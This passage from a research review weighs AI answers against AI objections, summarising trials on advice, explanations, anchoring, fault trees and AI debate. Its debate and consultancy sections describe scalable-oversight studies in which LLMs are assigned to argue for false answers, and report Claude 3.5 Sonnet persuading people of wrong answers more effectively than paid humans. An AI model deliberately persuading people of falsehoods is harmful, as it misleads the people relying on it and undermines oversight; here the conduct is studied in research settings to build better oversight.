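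| | Recommendations | Feedback on own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Said it was helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |

Investors generally reduce risk by spreading their money. After feedback, people's portfolios became more evenly spread across countries than after recommendations, but slightly less evenly across industries. Reicherts and colleagues describe the results with feedback as slightly better. The differences are small compared with the variation between people, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance.

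Participants spent nearly all the extra time writing out their plans, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Some of the benefit may have come from the writing, as with the investment memos that Nemeth recommends. A comparison group that wrote a plan but got no feedback would have shown how much. More people got new insights from recommendations than from feedback. The LLM was instructed not to suggest specific funds when it gave feedback, so it mostly commented on ideas people already had. A recommendation can be a consideration as well as an answer when it introduces an option the user had not thought of. Participants were evenly divided over which version they preferred.

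### What people can do afterwards

People who rely on answers may lose the ability to decide without them, or never acquire it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an older trial that measured this directly. People chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters, first for five characters without help, then for 14 with or without an AI, then for another five without help. The analysis covered 628 people. The AI always gave its answer, which was right for ten of the 14 characters, but the explanations differed.

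One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists reasons pilates suits her. A contrastive explanation starts with the answer most people would give, resistance training, and explains that pilates is better for flexibility. To produce contrastive explanations, the researchers trained a second model to predict what non-experts would choose.

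| | Right answers during the 14 cases | Right answers afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 43% |

Contrasting the AI's answer with the likely human choice improved later performance significantly more than an ordinary explanation did, without significantly reducing accuracy at the time. Contrasting it with the person's own first choice was not clearly better than an ordinary explanation, which is surprising because that comparison should be more relevant. People in that group also felt less competent, and perhaps they disliked being corrected.

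The gains over the group without AI are probably somewhat inflated, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% with an AI's help but did not apply this rule to the group without AI. This does not affect the comparison between kinds of explanation. A larger limitation is that the final test came a few minutes after the lesson, so the trial cannot show whether anyone kept the skill.

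Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether it gave an ordinary explanation or a contrast with the likely human choice. In these cases, people with AI were right only 14% of the time on average across all groups, the same as guessing, compared with 29% for people without AI. So people can learn to do a task better from a tool and still follow it when it is wrong.

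The trial also weakens one argument for withholding answers, since people learned from an AI that told them the answer first. Withholding the answer does not guarantee learning either. In Tian and colleagues' trial, people also judged five houses alone at the end, and the kind of help they had received did not significantly affect how much they had improved.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested several alternatives to ready-made answers with 85 students and recent graduates. The participants used an LLM to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins, then took a short test on each. One group had a standard LLM that gave full answers. In the other groups, the LLM did one of these things:

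- asked people to explain its answer back in their own words;
- presented counterarguments, common misconceptions and questions about them;
- gave hints, and revealed the solution only on request.

People with the standard LLM rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but averaged 1.90 out of 3 on the test. They averaged 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Hints improved puzzle scores by 1.14 standard deviations. With counterarguments, puzzle scores were 0.74 standard deviations higher and concept scores 0.32 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about 21 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. People also skipped most of the counterargument quizzes, answering only about 0.8 of the 2.5 they were offered per task.

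Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. The effect on time is unclear. According to the paper's text, people who explained answers back were faster on the concept task, but the signs in the results table suggest they were slower. The standard LLM also gave longer replies and lacked the summaries and quizzes available to the other groups, so the trial does not isolate the effect of counterarguments. It does suggest that people who get full answers may not realise how little they understood.

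### When the AI is much better than its user

For many decisions, getting the current one right matters more than learning from it. If the AI is far more accurate than its user, withholding its answer then leads to more mistakes. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI was right on 80% of ordinary emergency cases and physicians on 47%. If the AI only raised objections to the physicians' diagnoses, they would have to correct 62% of their wrong diagnoses and keep all their right ones to reach 80%. On the very hard cases, where the gap was wider, they would have to correct 73%. In the house-price trial, criticism led people who disagreed with the model to adopt its answer only 24% of the time.

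In the 2026 study, physicians had reference materials and the AI was still far ahead, so the gap is not just a result of denying doctors their usual tools. That was a fair complaint about an earlier test of the same system. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system solved up to 85% of published cases. The 21 doctors in that test scored 19.9%, but they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out.

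The trials with simpler models support the same conclusion. In the exercise trial, people given an ordinary explanation were right 58% of the time, while the AI was right 71% of the time. In the house-price trial, people given recommendations were right at most about 70% of the time, while the model was right 80% of the time. In both trials, people would have done better by copying every answer, because their attempts to spot the AI's mistakes lowered their accuracy overall.

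This argument depends on knowing that the AI is more accurate on the kind of question at hand, which researchers can establish when past questions have known answers. The argument is stronger if the user can also check the particular answer. Someone given a solution to the coin puzzle can work through the weighings to see whether it works, and a programmer can run the code. Hints would only slow them down, unless they wanted to learn. A diagnosis is often harder to check at the time, so a doctor who accepts one is relying mainly on the AI's record.

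### What an answer can miss

One reason to have AI offer considerations rather than answers is that its answers can be wrong. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 876 people answered questions with or without AI advice. Those who saw the advice were about 20 percentage points less accurate when nothing depended on their answers, and about 13 points less accurate when something was at stake. The loss depends on how often the advice is wrong, so these figures don't apply to AI advice in general. But the experiment shows that people can do worse with an AI's answer than without one, even when they have a reason to be careful.

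Objections are one way to reduce this risk, and the best evidence for this is the house-price trial. But the objections in that trial made people more sceptical of the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones. This problem grows as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to reject.

A more lasting reason to ask for considerations is that the user may know something the AI does not. Reicherts and colleagues give as examples a family's complicated circumstances in social care and a patient's preferences in medicine. An AI that is right 95% of the time on complete information may be right much less often when a decisive fact is missing. An objection can prompt the user to recall that fact, as in the example of the manager whose colleague is about to resign. The same applies to the user's aims, which the AI can't settle however accurate it has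 been.

None of the trials with a known right answer tested whether objections bring out facts that people did not think to mention. The people judging houses, incomes and exercise plans were given the same facts as the models, so they had almost nothing to add except general knowledge, which favours answers. A fairer trial would adapt the hidden profile tasks that researchers use with groups. Each participant would read a long file containing a few decisive facts, then describe the problem to an LLM in their own words. Some would get the LLM's recommendation and others its objections and questions. If objections are good at bringing out missing facts, the second group should do better, at least when the description left out something important.

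### Choosing between the two

There is good evidence for asking an AI for an answer when it is much more accurate than the user and has the relevant facts. In the exercise trial, an AI's recommendations nearly doubled people's accuracy. Answers are also better when time is short, because criticism, evidence and feedback all took longer. In the investment study, feedback doubled the time. Being able to check an answer should help, but this is mostly an inference, because none of these trials varied how easy checking was.

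Considerations look more attractive than answers when the AI is no better than its user, but the evidence is mixed. Tian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues in which showing people evidence for several options improved accuracy when the AI performed poorly. In the income trial, evidence did not reliably help, even though the model was only slightly better than people working alone.

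If the user will later have to work without the AI, the evidence supports giving hints and explanations that address likely mistakes. It does not yet show that objections build skill. It is plausible that considerations help when the user knows facts the AI doesn't or has unclear aims, but so far only arguments and examples support this.

A single problem can call for both AI answers and AI objections. The manager whose company is getting more complaints could ask an LLM to find the fault in the billing software, because an engineer can test the proposed fix. Whether to hire an engineer or a head of support depends on the budget, the colleague who is leaving and what the manager wants the company to be good at, so for that decision it is better to ask the LLM, "What am I missing?"

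## Can people tell sound objections from unsound ones?

A manager who asks an LLM "What am I missing?" will sometimes get a false objection, which does little harm if the manager recognises it as false. Several experiments have measured how often people notice when an AI argues for something untrue. Most come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The participants, called judges, usually choose between two answers, one right and one wrong.

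In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In consultancy, researchers assign a single model an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. Researchers mainly use consultancy as a comparison for debate, but it closely resembles telling an LLM to "argue against my plan", which also assigns the model a side.

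### Early debates about short stories

Early experiments found no benefit from showing people opposing arguments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people one argument for the right answer to a question about a story and one for a wrong answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counterarguments. People wrote all the arguments, and the 16 judges had five minutes for each judgement, too little to read the whole story.

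One question was about what mattered most to an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counterargument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

Judges who saw no arguments chose the right answer 75% of the time, chose a wrong one 17% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, and adding counterarguments hardly changed these rates. None of the differences was statistically significant. All the judges also saw extracts from the story, which had improved accuracy in the earlier experiment, so people could use the evidence but did not benefit from the arguments based on it.

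Later researchers hid the story from the judges and let the debaters quote from it, and debate then led to more right answers than consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage shrinks when judges can see the story, so some of it probably came from debaters finding the relevant passages. The baseline was also easier to beat, because a consultant misleads the judge half the time, whereas Parrish and colleagues had compared debate with having no arguments at all.

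### An objection with no reply

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how well people filter objections. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They gave a first answer, spent three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which they could question, and answered again.

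In about half of the consultancy sessions, the model happened to argue against the person's first answer, which makes its case a one-sided objection. When the first answer was wrong, so that the objection pointed towards the truth, people switched 75% of the time. When the first answer was right, they still switched 51% of the time. (An argument for a true answer can contain mistakes, so this is only a rough test of soundness.)

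People did better than chance at telling sound objections from unsound ones, but half of those who started with the right answer abandoned it when given a false case against it. Because most people (63%) had started with the right answer, accuracy fell to 59%. If people switched at the same rates in other decisions, an LLM that always argued against their first answer would improve accuracy only when fewer than about 60% of first answers were right.

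### Debates about unfamiliar science

People have often heard a lot about COVID-19, but most know little about the ten scientific and technological topics used in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The 507 participants in its human experiments were not allowed to look anything up.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that someone had developed supersonic aircraft or that no one had. They then chose between two specific ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Next, some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. One copy pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other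 argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Other participants questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

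The result for debate is encouraging but modest. The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance, although the difference in how much they improved is harder to explain that way. There was no control group that simply reconsidered its answers, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering.

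The figures in both papers also show how many people went from wrong to right and from right to wrong:

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 35% | 11% |

In both trials, debate did better than consultancy because far fewer people abandoned a right answer, which is what we would hope a reply to a bad objection would achieve. Debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did.

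A reply to an objection can also protect a mistake. In the COVID-19 trial, people corrected a wrong answer 75% of the time after hearing a one-sided case against it, but 45% of the time when a second model defended it. (The consultancy rows also include sessions in which the model agreed with the person.) So hearing both sides made people less likely to change their minds, whether they were right or wrong at first. It may also have helped them tell true from false, since d′ was 0.90 for debate and 0.65 for one-sided objections, but this difference could be due to chance. Changing their minds less often helped in this trial because most people started out right. At these rates, debate would make people less accurate than they were at first if more than about 75% of first answers were right.

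### Prior beliefs and panels

In the science debates, participants' accuracy on the specific question depended heavily on their general beliefs. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those who started with the true general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who started with the false one, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The second group gained more but also had more mistakes to correct, and neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

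Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate would help people answer a related question. Someone who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 51% on the original question before the debate and 58% on the related question afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether people had revised their wider view or only one answer.

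Combining several people's judgements helped more than having people discuss them. The researchers grouped participants who had read the same debate into 72 artificial panels of three and took each panel's majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. These panels reused judgements from the other experiments, so they are not independent evidence that debate works.

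In a separate condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read the debate, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and was 62% after the discussion. Their confidence rose during the discussion even though their accuracy did not. When one person instead discussed the question with two LLMs that argued opposite sides, accuracy went from 54% to 57%, which could also be chance. Discussion helped in the airline experiment because committee members knew different facts, whereas here everyone had read the same debate and had little new to tell each other.

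### LLMs as judges

A tool could also have a second LLM filter objections before the user sees them. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped LLM judges less reliably than it helped people. Of the five commercial models they tested without assigning them a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The commercial models probably had little to learn from a debate because they already knew many of the facts.

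The researchers also gave LLM judges true or false general beliefs and had them deliberate in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 17% of the time but corrected a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11% and 28%. Several copies of the same model are a poor safeguard because they tend to conform to a mistaken majority. The human experiments did not test whether people do the same.

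Elasky and colleagues also used only LLM judges, but their tasks had answers a computer can check. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic made the judge clearly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In those three pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions and rejected almost no additional correct ones.

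The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. A good criticism of a program might name an input that makes the program fail, so the judge can work through that input. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often reported the disagreement without checking who was right. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, but it fits the idea that an objection is most useful when it gives the reader something specific to test.

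### Checking can make a mistake look right

One safeguard is to have people check what the AI tells them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 UK freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also got six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

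After some 16 hours of research each, people with the guiding questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74% of the time. They would have done as well by copying every answer. (Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers were also right 73% of the time.)

People became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading them, and more confident still after researching them. Over many wrong answers, average confidence should fall, because anyone who finds a contradiction should become much less confident, even if those who search properly and find none become somewhat more confident. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". The researchers call this confirmation bias. The topics were also difficult for non-experts, so many may not have recognised a contradiction when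 they saw one.

The guiding questions resemble an AI's attempt to raise considerations about its own answer. For every wrong answer, an expert thought at least one of the six questions could lead a non-expert towards the truth, but on average only 39% of them could. People given the questions became less confident in GPT-4's right answers than people without them did, but no less confident in its wrong ones, which is worse than if the questions had had no effect.

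An earlier and longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes in full a preliminary experiment whose results were more favourable to two-sided arguments. In it, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who had read both were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a reliable improvement. But those who had read both moved less towards the answer GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly. On average, someone who began 50% confident in that answer would have ended about 74% confident after reading both arguments and 83% confident without them. When GPT-3.5's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate.

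The researchers had not planned this last comparison, and the main experiment had no two-sided condition, so it needs replicating. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because GPT-3.5 was usually right.

These experiments used answers, but a one-sided objection is likely to cause the same problem. Suppose an LLM wrongly tells the manager that the favourite candidate's last team was unhappy. The manager searches online, finds that two people left the team that year, and takes this as confirmation. If the LLM had said the team was happy, the manager might have seen the same two departures as ordinary turnover.

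### Why fluency is a poor guide

People often judge whether an argument is sound by how well it is written. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, show how badly this can mislead them when an LLM writes the argument. In their first experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz for money. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned this partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz-taker.

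| | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

(The figures are the share of questions people answered correctly. People working alone scored 70.2%.)

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones. People's scores in the two cases averaged 69%, about the same as when they worked alone, so Claude's help and harm nearly cancelled out. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers, although this compares people from two separate experiments.

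Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used seven times as many difficult words. But length did not clearly explain why people believed it. The best predictor of whether they did was how often it used words such as "absolutely" and "completely". This part of the analysis was exploratory, and such words may only be correlated with something else that persuades people.

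Confident, detailed writing suggests that an objection is sound only if sound objections are more often written that way than unsound ones. That may be true of colleagues, who have less to say in support of a false claim. But if an LLM writes this way whether or not its objection is sound, readers can't use the style to judge the objection. Similarly, a group learns nothing from the mere fact that a devil's advocate objected, because the role requires objecting. Someone who has learned from colleagues to trust confident, detailed writing will also trust the LLM's unsound objections.

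Over the ten questions, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success in arguing for right ones did not fall significantly. People seem to have become better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, rather than more suspicious of all arguments. But Claude was misleading them about half the time, and an LLM that rarely makes false objections gives its user far less practice at spotting them.

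### When a bad objection is exposed

An objection has to rely on evidence that the particular user can check. A programmer can run the input that supposedly breaks a program, but a freelancer with 20 minutes and a search engine often can't settle a point of evidence law, even though the relevant rules are public. It would help if the LLM gave the source of each objection and said what would show it to be false.

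A reply from the other side reduces the damage from false objections, but there is little evidence that the exchange needs to be long. Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to their LLM judges, and counterarguments had not helped the human readers in 2022 either. It may therefore be enough to ask once for the best case for and against each objection. The manager is still likely to get a skilful defence of a bad plan now and then, and checking two arguments takes longer than checking one.

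The user also needs some relevant knowledge, and having the right general opinion is not enough. In the COVID-19 trial, people with mainstream views abandoned a right answer 61% of the time when given a one-sided false case, compared with 39% for sceptics. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones, and sceptics may have been harder to persuade. More specific knowledge would be a better defence. Anyone who remembers Concorde can dismiss the argument that there were no supersonic airliners to ban, and a manager who has run a support team will know whether two departures in a year are unusual.

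## Does seeing the AI's ideas first narrow a person's own thinking?

Reading an LLM's list of objections may stop a manager from thinking of others, even if the manager can recognise every false objection on the list. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence for decades, mostly by testing how seeing a number affects people's own estimates.

### Anchors

Anchoring is the influence of a first number, answer or idea on later judgement. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune, then asked them to estimate the percentage. Those who had seen the number 10 estimated 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

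Knowledge and effort offer little protection against anchoring. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) describes a study in which experienced estate agents inspected a house and still valued it more than $7,000 higher or lower depending on the listing price they had seen. A listing price does carry some information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. In other studies, people did no better when researchers offered a prize for accuracy or warned them about the bias and its direction. In three replications with 657 people in total, Röseler (2024) found that anchoring was robust and that a warning again made no detectable difference.

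Mussweiler and Strack explain anchoring by what comes to mind. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first checks whether 40,000 could be right, and thinks of Mercedes and BMW. These examples are still in mind when they estimate the average price, so the estimate is high. Other researchers have failed to replicate one of the main findings behind this explanation, so the anchoring effect is better established than its cause. If the explanation is roughly right, an LLM could anchor people without giving a number or an answer, just by bringing some considerations to mind and not others.

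### What the list leaves out

The best evidence that a list can do this comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways in which something can go wrong, and theirs showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Some saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. They should have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems". The researchers also tested mechanics with about 15 years of experience:

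| Share of failures put down to | Students, full diagram | Students, shortened diagram | Mechanics, full diagram | Mechanics, shortened diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and engine | 53% | 86% | 56% | 79% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | not shown | 38% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| What "other" should have been | | 47% | | 44% |

The students moved only about 6 of the missing 39 percentage points to "other" and spread most of the rest over the branches they could see. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 15 of their missing 38 points to "other", though there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more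 about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still did not fully adjust.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram thought cars failed to start less often overall, so a short list of concerns might make a plan look safer than it is. When the researchers split one branch of the diagram into two, people thought the problems it covered were more important. An LLM that turns a worry about the favourite candidate's experience into two objections could likewise make that worry seem more important.

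A disclaimer is unlikely to solve the problem. People doing the car task were told in the instructions that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", and they still underestimated what was missing. They may have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes, which is usually sensible. It is much less sensible to assume this about an LLM's list when the LLM has no information that a key colleague is about to resign.

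The fault-tree studies did not use an AI, but researchers could easily repeat them with one. They could show some people an LLM's account of all six known problems with a business plan, and show others an account of only three. Both groups would then estimate how likely each listed problem was to make the plan fail, and how likely "anything else" was to do so. A third group would list problems without seeing either account, to show how many of the three omitted problems people would have found for themselves.

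### Considering the opposite

Objections can also widen people's thinking. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) studied two biases in two experiments with 150 people. People judge new evidence on issues such as the death penalty by whether it suits their view, and they test their impressions of someone's personality in a one-sided way. Getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced both biases more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The experiments did this with either an explicit instruction or materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The materials are closer to an LLM's objections, because people did not have to think of the opposite unprompted.

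Mussweiler and Strack tested the technique on anchoring. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and car dealers and told each of them he thought it should sell for either about 2,800 or about 5,000 marks. Before asking for their own valuations, he told half of them that a friend thought this price was too high (or too low) and asked for arguments against it. In *Designing to Debias* (2020), by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and rated an employee's performance. Some first gave two reasons why the number they had seen was too high or too low.

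| Judgement | Gap between high and low anchors | Gap after giving reasons against the anchor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Deadline for emails | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |
| Performance rating (out of 100) | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

The reductions were smaller in the larger study, and they are probably the better guide to what to expect. Even so, when people came up with two reasons themselves, the bias fell by a third to a half, whereas warnings do not seem to reduce it. Nagtegaal and colleagues used short fictional scenarios, so the effect on a real performance review could differ.

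### How an objection becomes an anchor

A further experiment by Mussweiler and Strack shows why this is not simply a cure. They asked 31 students how likely it was that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. Each student first compared one probability with 80% and the other with 20%, believing that the figures were random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none. The table shows how far the average estimate was above or below the overall average, in standard deviations:

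| Anchor | No arguments | Arguments that it would happen | Arguments that it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.37 | +0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.12 | −0.67 |

Arguing against the anchor reversed its effect. Students who saw 80% and argued against it ended up with lower estimates than students who saw 20% and argued against that. On average, the direction of the arguments moved estimates by 0.97 standard deviations and the anchor moved them by 0.65. These figures are rough because each group had about ten students, but they suggest that arguments move estimates in the direction they support, wherever the person started. Mussweiler and Strack accept that considering the opposite can therefore make an accurate judgement less accurate.

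An objection can stop someone fixating on one idea but make them fixate on another. Suppose the manager has settled on the most experienced candidate, and an LLM points out that this person has only led large teams. The manager stops treating experience as decisive, which is an improvement, but now compares all three candidates on how well they would work alone and stops considering the fault in the billing software. Researchers who measured only whether the manager still preferred the original favourite would record a success and miss the new fixation.

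### When the AI's reasons crowd out the user's facts

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether an AI's reasons lead people to neglect something only they know. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and predicted, for 40 candidates, who should be hired. For the first 20 they saw ratings of education and experience, as the AI did. For the other 20 they also saw a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This was the most important of the three ratings, and the researchers told participants that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, people made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. Some also saw the AI's reasoning, in a brief or a long version:

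| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, both having the same ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only the person had the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the personality rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People with the personality rating should have trusted the AI less, because the task was designed so that the rating would make them more accurate than the AI. They did trust it less, but those who had read its reasoning did not lower their trust enough, which led to a small but real loss. Part of the difference in the last row may also come from a higher starting point, since reading the reasoning made people slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same ratings.

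The AI's reasoning could only discuss education and experience, so it may have drawn attention away from personality, as the shortened diagram drew attention away from the ignition. But people always saw a recommendation along with the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether reasons alone would lead people to neglect what they know. Participants also had the personality rating in front of them, and a manager who had to recall a fact the AI left out might be more likely to miss it.

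An AI's answers can also change how sure people are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate the chance that they were right. Some then saw an LLM's answer, and everyone could revise. On their own, people overestimated their accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Seeing the LLM's answer made them 5.6 to 7 points more accurate, but their confidence rose by more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. When they also saw how confident the LLM was, their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

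These changes came from people who had been less sure of their first answer. The more confident half hardly changed. The LLMs in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old and were badly overconfident, so a better calibrated model might do less harm. The result is still a reason to be careful about attaching a confidence figure to an objection, because the figure can also anchor people's judgment.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

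If reading an AI's view distorts people's judgement, one option is for the person and the AI to judge separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simple version in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues recombined more than 41,000 decisions from earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

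Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. The difference arose when the AI disagreed with the first person:

| Share of final decisions that were right | Person who received AI advice | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AI disagreed and was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI disagreed and was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice anchored on their own first answer and mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. That protected them from the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so they lost more than they gained.

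The comparison somewhat flatters separate judgements, because they used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and the advice condition never did. The method also needs reasonably accurate people. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the two people are right, and where only the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 70% of the time (h = 0.7) and the AI is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), the result is about 0.83, better than either alone. With the same h, the result beats the AI alone only when the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. In the one dataset where people were barely better than chance, some groups who saw the AI's advice with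 an explanation did better than separate judgements.

All of these were choices between two answers. A similar procedure for considerations would have the manager and the LLM each write a list of concerns, and a colleague review any concern that appears on only one list. Berger and colleagues' results make this procedure worth testing, but they do not show that it works.

### When everyone reads the same objections

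An objection that helps each reader can still make a group worse. Suppose a company asks 100 employees to estimate next month's complaints and takes the average. Each employee is typically wrong by 50. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out and the average is typically wrong by only 5. The general formula for n people, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, is

error of the average = individual error × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

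Now suppose everyone reads the same objections, which reduce each person's typical error to 40 but give the errors a correlation of 0.2. The company's estimate, the average, is then typically wrong by about 18, more than three times as much as before, even though each person's estimate has improved. Something similar may have happened in the forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, where a biased assistant helped individuals but made the median forecast worse.

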